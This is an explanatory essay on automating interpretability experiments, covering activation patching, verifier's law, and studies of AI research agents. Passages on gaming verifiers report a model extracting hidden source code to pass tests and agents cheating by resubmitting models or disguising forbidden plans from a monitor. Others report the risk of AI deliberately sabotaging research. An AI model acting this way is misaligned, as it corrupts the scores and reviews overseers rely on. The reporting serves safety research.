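# Cheap Verification and the Automation of Interpretability Experiments

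## What does the argument claim, and who makes it?

Interpretability is the study of how the inner workings of a trained neural network produce its behaviour. Much of the work consists of experiments in which a researcher changes something inside the network, runs it again and measures how the output differs. These experiments need no laboratory and often finish within seconds. Several writers on AI safety have concluded that interpretability is a good field to hand over to AI systems, which could run far more of these experiments than people can.

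Suppose an AI system is studying a language model that predicts "Anna" as the next word after "Anna and Tom went to the shop, and Tom gave the bag to". The AI system claims that one small part of the model, an attention head, copies the name from the start of the sentence to the end. (Researchers have described heads of roughly this kind in GPT-2, a small language model from 2019.) Anyone with a copy of the model can test the claim by replacing the head's output and checking the new prediction, which takes a few seconds on a small model.

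### What the test involves

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next word. It calculates these probabilities in many steps, using numbers called weights that are set during training and stay fixed afterwards. A component is a part of the network that you can study separately, such as a layer or an attention head. Attention heads move information from earlier words to later ones. A component's activation is the set of numbers it produces for a given input, so it varies from sentence to sentence.

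To test the name-copying head, the experimenter needs a second sentence that has "Clara" where the first has "Anna". The model processes the second sentence, and the experimenter stores the head's activation. Then the model processes the first sentence again, with the stored activation in place of the head's own. If the head copies names, it should now deliver "Clara", and the prediction should move that way. One measure of the movement is

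D = log p(Anna) − log p(Clara),

where p is the probability that the model gives to each name and log is the natural logarithm. Say that D falls from 3 to 0.5. Then "Anna" was about 20 times as probable as "Clara" before the replacement, and less than twice as probable after it.

This procedure is called activation patching. It is one kind of causal intervention, a deliberate change to a network's activations or weights that shows how the output responds. Another kind, ablation, removes a component's contribution by setting it to zero or to an average value. A third, steering, adds a chosen direction to the activations to push the output towards a concept. *You and Your Research Agent*, an account by the interpretability company Goodfire of its work with AI agents, gives a simple example of steering. An agent took the difference between an image generator's activations for smiling faces and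 for frowning faces, and injected that difference into new images.

A behaviour usually involves more than one component, so researchers look for circuits, which are sets of components and connections that together carry out a task. The name-copying head might belong to a circuit in which other heads register that "Tom" has already occurred twice. A single activation can also mix several kinds of information. To separate them, researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rebuilds each activation from a few directions chosen from a large set. These directions, called SAE features, often match recognisable concepts. In Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences, researchers from Goodfire and the Arc Institute found a feature that is active on regions containing ribosomal RNA.

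### The argument in steps

With these terms the argument is short.

1. Research with fast, checkable feedback is the easiest to hand to an AI.
2. Causal interventions give interpretability such feedback.
3. So interpretability experiments are good candidates for automation.

Step 1 is a general idea about AI, and the researcher Jason Wei has called a version of it the verifier's law. Step 2 depends on the fact that a network, unlike most objects of study, is stored in a computer's memory, where a program can read and overwrite any number in it. The conclusion in step 3 covers only experiments. It extends to interpretability research as a whole if we add the unstated premise that the intervention checks what the researcher wants to know.

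The corresponding premise is trivial in chess, because a player wants to win and the rules determine who has won, but it is a substantial assumption in interpretability. In the patching test, D fell from 3 to 0.5 when the experimenter replaced one head's activation. The claim that this head copies names is an interpretation of what the head does, and the result is only evidence for it. Several other interpretations fit the same result. The head might copy any word that occurs just once in the sentence, whether or not it is a name. It might copy whichever person comes first, since Anna and Clara both come first in their sentences. Or it might not affect the output directly, and instead pass the name to a later head that copies it.

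An experimenter can then distinguish between these accounts, for example by testing sentences about objects or reversing the order of the two people. Those tests also take seconds, which supports the argument. But someone has to think of the rival accounts, which the first test doesn't reveal, and design sentences for which they predict different results.

### Carlsmith's case for empirical research

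None of the writers discussed here makes the argument in exactly these steps. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith comes closest in his 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* His subject is broader than interpretability, since he asks whether AI could do alignment research, the attempt to make AI systems behave as people intend, at the level of the best human experts. Much of his answer depends on evaluation. If people can tell whether an AI is doing a task the way they want, they can use those judgments to train it, or at least keep adjusting it until it improves.

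Carlsmith sorts research by how people judge it. In "number-go-up" work, they mainly ask whether a clear metric improved, such as a model's accuracy in predicting internet text. Research on making AI more capable includes a lot of this work. "Normal science" covers fields like biology and physics, where people ask fuzzier questions, such as whether an experiment was done well, whether the interpretation fits the rest of the data, and what it predicts next. He also puts mathematics here because it has strong methods of checking. The third category is "conceptual" research, and his main examples are philosophy and futurism. In these fields people can only think and argue, because no experiment or proof can settle the matter in time.

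The division depends on how the work can be evaluated, not on the kind of thinking behind it. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual achievement, but Carlsmith does not class it as conceptual research, because physicists could judge it by its mathematics and its predictions. A topic can also change class. Earlier discussions of whether AI systems would deceive their trainers were largely theoretical, but some of the hypotheses became testable once models grew capable enough.

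Carlsmith classifies circuit analysis as normal science. His example is work by Lindsey and colleagues in 2025, who analysed the circuits behind several behaviours of a language model and then intervened on the relevant features to validate the causal structure they had proposed. Such work is not number-go-up research, even though patching produces a number, because a large drop in D is not a better outcome than a small one. An AI that searched for the heads with the largest effects would have a clear target and would get good at finding them, but this would not establish what those heads do.

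Carlsmith's optimism about this kind of work rests partly on a comparison with neuroscience, where he thinks limited experimental access to the brain has slowed progress. The interpretability researcher Chris Olah has drawn a similar contrast. Empirical alignment research seems to Carlsmith "an unusually empowered empirical discipline", because researchers have strong access to a model's behaviour and internals and can test hypotheses at "computer-speeds", without waiting for slower physical processes. The experiments also often need much less computing power than capabilities research. He allows for exceptions, such as experiments that had to repeat the initial training of large models in different forms. Patching a finished model needs comparatively little computing power.

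This supports step 2, but Carlsmith draws a moderate conclusion from it. He expects empirical alignment research to be about as hard to evaluate as physics, biology or neuroscience, and harder than number-go-up work. He also grants that someone must still interpret the results and weigh competing interpretations. He replies that this is true of every empirical science, and that an interpretation will often make further predictions that can be tested. This is a reasonable answer to the missing premise when the rival interpretations predict different things and somebody has thought to compare them. But checking an interpretation this way takes many experiments and some judgement, so it falls well short of the instant feedback that step 2 suggests.

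*Prospects for alignment automation*, a proposal from the same year, states the link between checking and automation more bluntly. But its check is whether an interpretability method helps with tasks held back while the method was developed, and interventions are not central to the proposal.

### Karnofsky's "digital neuroscience"

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, is another writer who might be expected to make the argument. In *High-level hopes for AI alignment* (2022), he used the term "digital neuroscience" for the hope that people will learn to read, and perhaps rewrite, the "digital brains" of AI systems. They could then find out directly what a system is aiming at, instead of inferring it from behaviour, as they must today. He described several degrees of success. "Basic mind-reading" would reveal whether a system is being deceptive or has a goal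 nobody intended. "Advanced mind-reading" would explain its reasoning in detail, including how a worrying aim arose. A further step, "mind-writing", would alter the network directly. He put the chance of reaching at least basic mind-reading at around 50/50 if transformative AI was less than a decade away.

Karnofsky's essay barely connects any of this to automation. He remarks that networks might become easier to decode "if we can start to use AI for help decoding AI", but doesn't develop the idea. He does discuss AI systems that do alignment research, but as part of a separate hope that developers can make AI safe by limiting what it knows or how far ahead it plans.

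Karnofsky made the connection a few months later, in *Success without dignity*. He wrote that interpretability looks particularly promising for automated research, because AI systems could quickly work through large numbers of analyses and reach a conclusion about how some larger system thinks. In a footnote, he adds that large numbers of fairly narrow automated researchers could share the work. He supports the argument's conclusion because AI systems could do a lot of analysis and divide it among themselves, but he does not make its central claim, that interpretability results are easy to check. A conclusion about how a system thinks is also an interpretation, and running many analyses quickly may not be enough to produce one.

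### Running, interpreting and trusting

People often treat three claims about automated interpretability as one: that AI can run the experiments, that it can interpret them, and that people can trust the outcome. The evidence for these claims differs a great deal.

The best-supported claim is that AI can run the experiments. Goodfire's agent, Scribe, has located neurons in GPT-2 that take part in reciting the digits of pi. When researchers gave it Evo 2, a sparse autoencoder and the *E. coli* genome and asked it to find interesting features, it found the same ribosomal RNA feature that the human team had published. Under some plans, the AI would also choose which experiments to run. The *Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026) describes an agent that takes a user's complaint about a model's answer and chooses among steering, activation patching, editing the weights and other methods. Unlike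 in most research, though, people could recognise at once that the agent's Evo 2 finding was real, because they already knew of the feature.

Interpreting is harder, and here Goodfire comes close to denying step 2. A software agent can run a suite of tests and keep revising until the program passes. In research, the company writes, "there is no such verifiable reward", so an agent struggles to decide whether an experiment is finished and whether its results are correct. Goodfire's agents tended to be too optimistic. They treated obviously flawed results as discoveries, such as 100 per cent accuracy caused by a bug. One called an F1 score of 0.5, on a scale where 1 is perfect, "meaningful signal". Goodfire made these observations in the period of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, and expected many of the faults to disappear as models improved.

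Newer evidence suggests that the difficulty has narrowed but remains. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) tested ten configurations of frontier agents on 20 tasks involving SAE features. The agents came near the expert baseline at distinguishing concepts in a model's activations but fell well short of it at causal steering. Successful investigations stood out for careful hypothesis testing, well-chosen counterexamples and accurate reading of the feedback, rather than for the amount of exploration. This is a problem for arguments that rely on running many experiments, like Karnofsky's, because cheap experiments allow more exploration, which these agents did not lack.

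Trust is another problem, because an AI may interpret an experiment correctly without people having a good way to know that it has. Goodfire says human verification is the main bottleneck on how many experiments its agents can usefully perform. Carlsmith adds that an AI might sabotage research on purpose. He compares this to an employer reviewing an employee's code. The review may be good enough to catch innocent mistakes but still miss bugs the employee is trying to hide. A patching test offers some protection because a second person can repeat it, but getting the same number again doesn't confirm the interpretation.

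One response is to automate the reviewing too. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, built an agent that examines an interpretability study's code and data alongside the written paper. It agreed with human judges more than 80 per cent of the time and raised 51 issues that the human reviewers had missed. Because the reviewers missed these issues, agreement with them is an imperfect measure of accuracy. Chenhao Tan, a co-author, argues in the talk *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* that automation will not advance the field unless evaluation is partly automated as well. He lists claims of ablation studies that the code does not support among the failures of such evaluation agents, and says that tools for evaluating these agents do not yet exist.

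## Why would fast, checkable feedback make research easier to hand to an AI?

The feedback in the first step of the argument comes from a verifier, which can be a program, another AI model or a person that scores proposed answers. Developers can train an AI against a verifier, or use the verifier to pick the best of many attempts. The AI can use it to correct mistakes during the work, and people can rely on it to spend less time reviewing the result. Speed matters to all four uses, but each also requires something besides speed.

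### Four uses for a verifier

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, a verifier scores each attempt, and training adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* that automated verifiers can replace costly human labelling. Training needs so many scores that slow checks are hardly usable. On one machine, a million checks take less than 12 days at one second each, but more than a century at one hour each.

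Developers can also leave the model unchanged, generate many candidate answers and keep those that pass a check. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), researchers sampled 10,000 solutions to each of a set of maths problems. For many problems, correct solutions appeared only rarely, so choosing the most common answer would tend to miss them, whereas a reliable check would find them. Google's AlphaEvolve uses a refined version of this method on problems such as finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of a given size, where a good packing is valuable however many bad ones came before it.

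Choosing among finished attempts requires only a pass or fail for each, but an agent correcting its work partway through needs to know what went wrong, early enough to change course. A coding agent, for example, runs its program, reads the error message, changes the code and runs it again. A message that identifies the faulty line helps it much more than one that only reports a failure.

Human review takes less work when a check covers what the reviewer would otherwise have to examine. Anyone with the answer key to a maths competition can mark a final answer without following the working. Most checks cover less. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, an automated reviewer now reads every proposed change to the company's code. Anthropic estimates that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website,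 leaving the rest for somebody else to find.

### Verifier's law

Jason Wei's essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* is mainly about training. His law holds that the ease of training an AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He adds a prediction, that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify. He breaks verifiability down into five conditions:

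1. Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Fast to verify: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. Scalable to verify: a verifier can check many solutions at the same time.
4. Low noise: the score corresponds as closely as possible to the quality of the solution.
5. Continuous reward: it is easy to rank many solutions to the same problem, instead of only sorting them into right and wrong.

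Speed, the second condition, also makes the third easier to meet if each check needs little computing power, but it doesn't help with the other three. A fast check can be very noisy. For example, a program can count the words in an essay in a millisecond, but the count is almost useless for judging how good the essay is. A fast check can also lack a continuous reward. Anyone can multiply two proposed factors of a large number to see whether they are right, but a wrong guess gives little information about where to look next. Nor does speed ensure objective truth, since two experts can disagree about an explanation however quickly they read it.

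Wei supports the law with the history of AI benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models. Most of them are easy to verify, and AI has solved most of them so far. He also notes that a benchmark would struggle to become popular unless it met the first four conditions. This weakens the evidence, because a record of verifiable tasks can't show how AI would have done on tasks that are hard to verify.

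People can make a task easier to verify by doing work beforehand, such as writing an answer key or thorough tests for a program. This is often difficult in science. Wei's example is a diet of only bison and broccoli, which takes a moment to propose and years to test. Activation patching tests an interpretation in seconds, but it meets the fourth condition only to the extent that its score tracks whether the interpretation is correct.

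### A thousand hypotheses

When most hypotheses are wrong, even a check with a low error rate can pass more wrong ones than right ones. Suppose an AI proposes 1,000 hypotheses, of which 10 are right, and the check passes 95 per cent of the right ones and 5 per cent of the wrong ones. On average, 9.5 right hypotheses and 49.5 wrong ones pass, so only about 16 per cent of those that pass are right. If the check still passed 95 per cent of the right ones but only 0.1 per cent of the wrong ones, about one wrong hypothesis would pass, and about 91 per cent of those that passed would be right.

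In general, the share of passing hypotheses that are right is

ra / (ra + (1 − r)b),

where r is the share of all hypotheses that are right, a is the proportion of right ones that pass, and b is the proportion of wrong ones that pass. The number of hypotheses does not appear in the formula. With the weaker check, an AI that tested 100,000 hypotheses of the same quality would end up with 950 right ones and 4,950 wrong ones, which is still 16 per cent.

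Repeating the check helps if its errors are random, like noise in a measurement. A second round would then reduce the 49.5 wrong hypotheses to about 2.5 and keep 9 of the right ones, so about 78 per cent of the survivors would be right. But if a wrong hypothesis passes because the test can't distinguish it from the right one, as with the rival accounts of the name-copying head, it will pass every time.

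In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied models that keep producing programs until one passes its tests. More attempts don't make the tests less likely to accept a faulty program, so accuracy has an upper limit that more computing power can't raise. When they counted the harm done by accepting wrong programs, the best number of attempts was often below 10.

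Training tolerates noise better than selection does. Cai and colleagues devised corrections for reinforcement learning, one of which adjusts the rewards so that they are right on average. If a is the chance that a right answer passes and b the chance that a wrong one does, the reward is (1 − b)/(a − b) for a pass and −b/(a − b) for a fail. For the weaker check above, these are about 1.06 and −0.06. A right answer then gets an average reward of 1 and a wrong answer 0. Estimating a and b is hard without some cases where the answer is already known. The correction also doesn't identify which 9.5 of the 59 hypotheses are right.

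Even the weaker check saves work if a better one follows. If a person needs an hour to assess each hypothesis properly, they would spend 59 hours on those that pass instead of 1,000 on the full set. The saving disappears if people treat a pass as the final answer.

### Research with a score

AI systems have done very well at experiments with a clear score. Anthropic tests each model it releases by giving it code that trains a small AI model. Claude has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks, so it rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3 times. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times. Anthropic says a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach a speedup of 4 times.

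Running time meets all of Wei's conditions, and the agent can see the effect of each change. Anthropic warns that the size of the speedup depends on how inefficient the starting code is, and that it doesn't represent a real-world gain in training speed. Comparing models on the same code is more informative, but it doesn't isolate the contribution of feedback, because the newer model was also better at many other things.

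The company also reports a more open-ended project on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in about a week. Claude agents closed 97 per cent over 800 cumulative hours, using roughly $18,000 of computing. The agents designed the experiments themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

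A central question in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) was whether gains transfer. AI agents tried to train language models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on each kind for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, received a score and shared the result with the others before trying again.

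The score for a single benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score).

A model that went from 40 to 70 per cent would score 0.5. The researchers took the geometric mean of the scores on three to five benchmarks, so a method that made no progress on one of them scored zero overall. The agents never saw the test questions. A separate evaluation disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's performance in maths, general knowledge or following instructions.

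For all ten behaviours, the top method also improved the model's score on a benchmark that the researchers had hidden from the agents. The methods selected for further testing also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and did better than no treatment in nearly all of the simulated conversations. When the agents optimised just one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise. This is useful for designing verifiers, because several imperfect scores that fail in different ways can be harder to satisfy by accident than one.

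Chen and colleagues also asked 28 researchers with experience in AI safety for ideas, and gave them up to eight hours for each. The researchers contributed ideas for seven of the behaviours, and the best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers couldn't test or revise their ideas, while the agents' best method came from about 150 scored attempts and probably benefited from some luck. On three of the seven, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's other abilities, so the agents could win those easily. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, but it does show what selection and repeated correction can add, because only the agents had them. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model usage, while the researchers received $150 an hour.

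All of this depended on half-hour experiments. The authors expect some harder failures to appear only after an AI has worked for days, so agents studying those failures could try far fewer ideas.

### Research without a score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 agents two questions with no score to improve. The questions came from unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model for tables no longer resemble the data it is suited to. The agents had six days, $3,000 of model usage and credits for graphics processors. The papers' authors then reviewed what the agents had written.

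The agents did nearly all the engineering. They debugged their computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers, although people had to fix a fault in the software that ran the agents. The reviewers still rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started from hypotheses much like the authors' own early ideas, but abandoned them after tests on small or artificial data. In the detection project, the agent ruled out six approaches within 14 hours, with 110 hours left. It tried a few signals from inside the network without success and concluded that no useful signal existed there, which the reviewer called "a huge leap". The tests were quick enough, but the agent inferred too much from their failure.

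The agents had access to an AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision and raised many of the problems that the human experts later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when they should have redesigned the experiments. Feedback helps an agent correct itself only if the agent can tell which criticisms matter and think of something better to do.

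Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reliable AI reviewer could be used to train better research agents. They can't say whether theirs was reliable, because it was tested only on bad papers. In the calculation above, b was low but a is unknown, and a reviewer that rejects everything would have produced the same results.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Some of the researchers are also known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is imminent. The team repeated the detection project with GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's own agent software, and saw most of the same failures. The contrast with Chen and colleagues' results is still striking because both teams used Claude Opus 4.8. It fits Wei's law, but the two teams also defined success differently. Chen and colleagues' agents had to improve a set of scores, while the other team's agents had to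 write a paper good enough for a top conference.

### Gaming the verifier

The calculation with 1,000 hypotheses treats b, the proportion of wrong answers that pass, as fixed. But an AI under pressure to pass may search for wrong answers that get through. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found a related problem when it estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the model completes half the time. On some tasks the model exploited faults in the test environment or used forbidden methods. In one case it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

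METR normally counts these attempts as failures, which gives a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Leaving them out gives 71 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. Counting them as successes, as the automatic scores alone would have done, gives more than 270 hours, over twenty times the standard estimate. Someone therefore had to read what the model had done to interpret the scores. METR considers none of the three estimates robust.

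Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods their agents proposed. In 26 cases, the agent exploited a noisy check by resubmitting the same model in the hope of a better score. Others copied the format of a benchmark in their training data, or disguised a forbidden plan from the program that reviewed it. None of the 39 was among the methods the researchers reported. They used an AI monitor to look for cheating, so the true number may be higher, and they note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

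Human verifiers have the same weakness. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that when people train an AI to produce research they approve of, the remaining errors will tend to be those reviewers are least likely to catch. They worry most about tasks that lack clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. For such tasks, faster human feedback would mostly train the AI to be convincing.

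### Is checking easier than doing?

All four mechanisms assume that checking a piece of work is easier than producing it. The alignment researcher John Wentworth disputes this in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*. His counterexample is writing a computer program that halts, meaning that it eventually finishes. This is trivial to do, but no general procedure can decide, for every program, whether it halts. Wentworth thinks people's intuitions come from problems in the class NP, which are, roughly, those whose solutions are easy to check. If so, the claim that checking is easier than solving rests on problems that are easy to check by definition.

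One reply in the discussion was that people who delegate work can refuse anything they can't assess. If you ask for a program that halts and receive one you can't follow, you can ask for a simpler one. This works well when the checker finds the difficult cases unclear, but badly when a flawed answer looks clearly right, as it might if an AI were searching for answers that fool the checker.

Participants also disagreed about computer security. Proving that software has no vulnerabilities can be harder than writing secure software. But if someone points out a vulnerability, others can usually confirm it, so people could ask AI systems to point them out. Another participant objected that fixing every reported vulnerability doesn't establish that none remain.

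Wentworth returned to the dispute in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, where he attributes the more optimistic view to Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher. Wentworth believes most things in his house are worse than they need to be, in ways he has never noticed. Since other buyers don't notice either, manufacturers have little reason to fix them. He expects alignment research delegated to AI to have similar unnoticed flaws, because the people delegating it won't know what to look for. One commenter answered that buyers have limited time and only need a purchase to improve their lives, even if an expert could find faults in it. That is a fair argument about buying a refrigerator, but it is weaker for safety research, where a single unnoticed flaw could matter more than everything the work got right.

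Some interpretability results are easier to check than others. A patching test is easy to check because it concerns one sentence. The claim that an attention head copies names wherever they occur is harder to check because it covers countless sentences nobody has tried. No number of successful tests can fully confirm it, although a single failure would count against it.

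## What does a causal intervention on a network involve, and how cheap is it?

Patching one attention head takes three runs of the model and a little arithmetic. Testing every head in a small model takes thousands of runs, but these still finish within seconds. The time and compute needed rise steeply when the model is very large, when researchers test components in combination, or when the behaviour being studied takes hours to appear.

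### The indirect-object task

Researchers have developed many of these methods on sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The natural next word is "Mary", the indirect object, and the obvious mistake is "John", the subject. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small, the smallest version of GPT-2, completes such sentences. A simple procedure solves the task: list the names, remove any that occur twice and output the one left. The researchers made their sentences from 15 templates filled with random names, places and objects, so they could generate as many as they needed.

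A language model gives every token (a word or part of a word) a raw score, or logit, and then turns the logits into probabilities. The logit difference is

LD = logit(Mary) − logit(John).

The logit difference equals log p(Mary) − log p(John), the same measure as D in the example with Anna and Clara. Across 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small had an average logit difference of 3.56, which corresponds to the right name being about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. It gave the right name the higher probability in 99.3 per cent of them. But some other word may be more probable than either name, which presumably explains why GPT-2 small completed only 79.7 per cent of the sentences correctly in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026).

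The logit difference ignores the other words, which helps because some components make the model expect a name of any kind. These components raise both logits and leave the difference unchanged. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, also prefer the logit difference because components add to it in a fairly regular way. By contrast, a component that adds 2 to a logit might raise the word's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on how probable the word was before.

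### Patching one head

The experimenter needs a second sentence that has a different answer but is otherwise as similar as possible. One option is to change who gives the drink: "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". Now the answer is "John". Researchers call the original sentence the clean prompt and the altered one the corrupted prompt. The test has three steps:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and store its activations.
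2. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and record the logit difference.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one head's activation with the stored clean one. The model calculates everything after that point from the new value. Record the logit difference again.

The logit difference is always Mary's logit minus John's, so it should be positive in the clean run and negative in the corrupted run. The normalised effect of the patch is

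effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted).

Suppose the logit difference is 3.5 in the clean run, −2.5 in the corrupted run and 1.1 in the patched run. Then the effect is 3.6 / 6 = 0.6, so replacing one head's activation has restored 60 per cent of the difference between the two prompts. "John" was about 12 times as probable as "Mary" before the patch, and "Mary" is about three times as probable as "John" after it. An effect of 0 means the patch left the logit difference unchanged, and a negative effect means it pushed the model further towards "John".

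The result from a single pair of prompts can be misleading. Nanda notes in *Attribution Patching* that GPT-2 small has a fixed bias of about 1 towards "John" over "Mary", because "John" is the more common word. Running each pair again with the clean and corrupted prompts swapped cancels this bias, and averaging over many pairs reduces the effect of other quirks in particular prompts.

In the example with Anna and Clara, the patch went from the altered sentence into the original, which Heimersheim and Nanda call noising. They call the opposite direction, used in the example with John and Mary, denoising. Noising tests whether the original activation is necessary for the right answer, while denoising tests whether it is sufficient to restore that answer.

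The choice of corrupted prompt also matters, because a patch can only detect components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". This finds components that track which leader is named, but not those that register that the answer is a country, since both answers are countries. Somebody therefore has to decide what to vary and what to keep the same before any fast experiment can begin.

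### From one head to a circuit

An effect of 0.6 isn't enough to tell whether the head writes the name into the output itself or passes information to a later head that does. Wang and colleagues devised path patching to distinguish these cases. The experimenter lets the new activation reach only one chosen destination, such as the output or a particular later head, and every other head keeps its original activation.

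Wang and colleagues started at the output and worked backwards. They patched the direct path from each head to the output and found three heads that contributed strongly to the right answer and two that worked against it. The three helpful heads attended mostly to the indirect object, which suggested that they copied whatever name they attended to. To test this, the researchers used the heads' weights to calculate what each would output if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the top five predictions more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head.

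Wang and colleagues called these heads name movers. They then worked backward to heads that keep the name movers from attending to the repeated name, and from those to heads that detect the repetition. The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. Patching located most of them, but the researchers also had to inspect attention patterns, propose a function for each class and design a separate test of that function.

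### Ablation and steering

Ablation is simpler than patching because it doesn't need a corrupted prompt. Zero ablation can mislead, though, because zero is an arbitrary value and later parts of the network may depend on the head's usual level of activity. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results, so they used mean ablation, which replaces the head's activity with its average over a set of reference sentences.

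The reference sentences determine what an ablation removes. Wang and colleagues used sentences from the same templates with three unrelated names, so that no name occurred twice. The average over these sentences still carries the information that a name should come next, since that is true of every sentence, but not that a particular name has occurred twice.

Steering adds something to an activation:

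h ← h + αd.

Here h is the activation at some point in the network, d is the direction the experimenter adds, and α sets the strength. If h is (2, 1), d is (0, 1) and α is 3, the new activation is (2, 4). Real activations have hundreds or thousands of numbers. In Goodfire's image example, d was the difference between smiling and frowning faces. The direction can also come from an SAE feature. Experimenters usually try several values of α, since a small push may have no visible effect and a large one may make the output nonsense.

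*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists steering a model, editing its knowledge and monitoring it among the ways interpretability might contribute to AI safety. Generating text takes about as much computation with steering as without, because the addition is trivial compared with the rest of the calculation.

### What a full sweep costs

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. Patching each head on 100 pairs of prompts takes 144 × 100 = 14,400 patched runs, plus 200 runs on the clean and corrupted prompts.

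As a rule of thumb, a language model performs about two operations (additions or multiplications) per weight for each token it processes. GPT-2 small has about 124 million weights, so a 15-token prompt takes about 3.7 × 10^9 operations, and the 14,400 patched runs take about 5 × 10^13. A modern graphics processor built for AI can in principle do well over 10^14 operations per second, but small models use such chips inefficiently, so the times below assume 10^13 per second.

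| Patches tested on 100 prompt pairs (GPT-2 small) | Patched runs | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|
| One head | 100 | 0.04 seconds |
| Each of the 144 heads | 14,400 | 5 seconds |
| Each head at each of 15 token positions | 216,000 | 80 seconds |
| Each pair of heads | 1.03 million | 6 minutes |
| Each set of three heads | 48.7 million | 5 hours |
| Every possible set of heads | 2 × 10^45 | 3 × 10^34 years |

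These times cover only the model's calculations. A researcher will usually spend longer writing the code and choosing the prompts than waiting for the sweep to finish.

### Estimating all the effects at once

Attribution patching estimates the effect of every patch without performing any of them. It uses the gradient, which measures how quickly the logit difference changes as each number inside the network changes. The estimate for a head is

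estimated change in LD = (a_clean − a_corrupted) · g,

where a_clean and a_corrupted are the head's activations in the two runs, and g is the gradient for that head in the corrupted run. The dot means that you multiply the matching numbers and add up the results.

To continue the invented example, suppose the head's activation is a single number, 2 in the clean run and 0.5 in the corrupted run, and the gradient is 2. The estimated change is 1.5 × 2 = 3, which gives a normalised effect of 3 / 6 = 0.5. The real patch gave 0.6. The estimate is a little low because it uses the gradient at 0.5 for the whole change from 0.5 to 2.

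Attribution patching is fast because a single backward pass, the calculation developers use to train networks, produces the gradients for all the heads at once. Each pair of prompts needs two ordinary (forward) passes and one backward pass, however many components the researcher tests. As *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) explains, patching k components on n examples takes a number of passes proportional to n × k, while attribution patching takes a number proportional to n.

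A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so attribution patching on 100 pairs with GPT-2 small takes the equivalent of 400 forward passes instead of 14,600. That saves only a few seconds, which hardly anyone needs, but the saving is much greater on the larger GPT-2 XL, which has 1,200 heads. Nanda calculates that testing each head at each position of a 100-token prompt would take 120,000 patched runs. Attribution patching takes the equivalent of about four forward passes, a 30,000-fold saving.

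### What the estimates miss

Nanda found the estimates decent for small parts of the network, like the output of one head, but poor for the residual stream, the running total that every layer reads from and adds to, because patching it changes a lot at once. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) compared estimated with real effects in a small model that completes descriptions of Python code. A straight-line fit to the estimates accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in the real effects (R² = 0.27).

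*AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) identifies two reasons why attribution patching misses components that matter. One is saturated attention. A head divides its attention among the tokens in fractions that add up to 1. If nearly all of it is on one token, small changes barely move it, so the gradient is close to zero, even though a real patch might be large enough to shift the attention elsewhere.

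The other is cancellation, which can occur when a component raises the logit difference directly but lowers it through its influence on later components. If the direct effect is 5 and the indirect effect is −4.5, the total is 0.5. Overestimating the size of the indirect effect by 10 per cent, as −4.95, reduces the total to 0.05 and makes the component look a tenth as important as it is.

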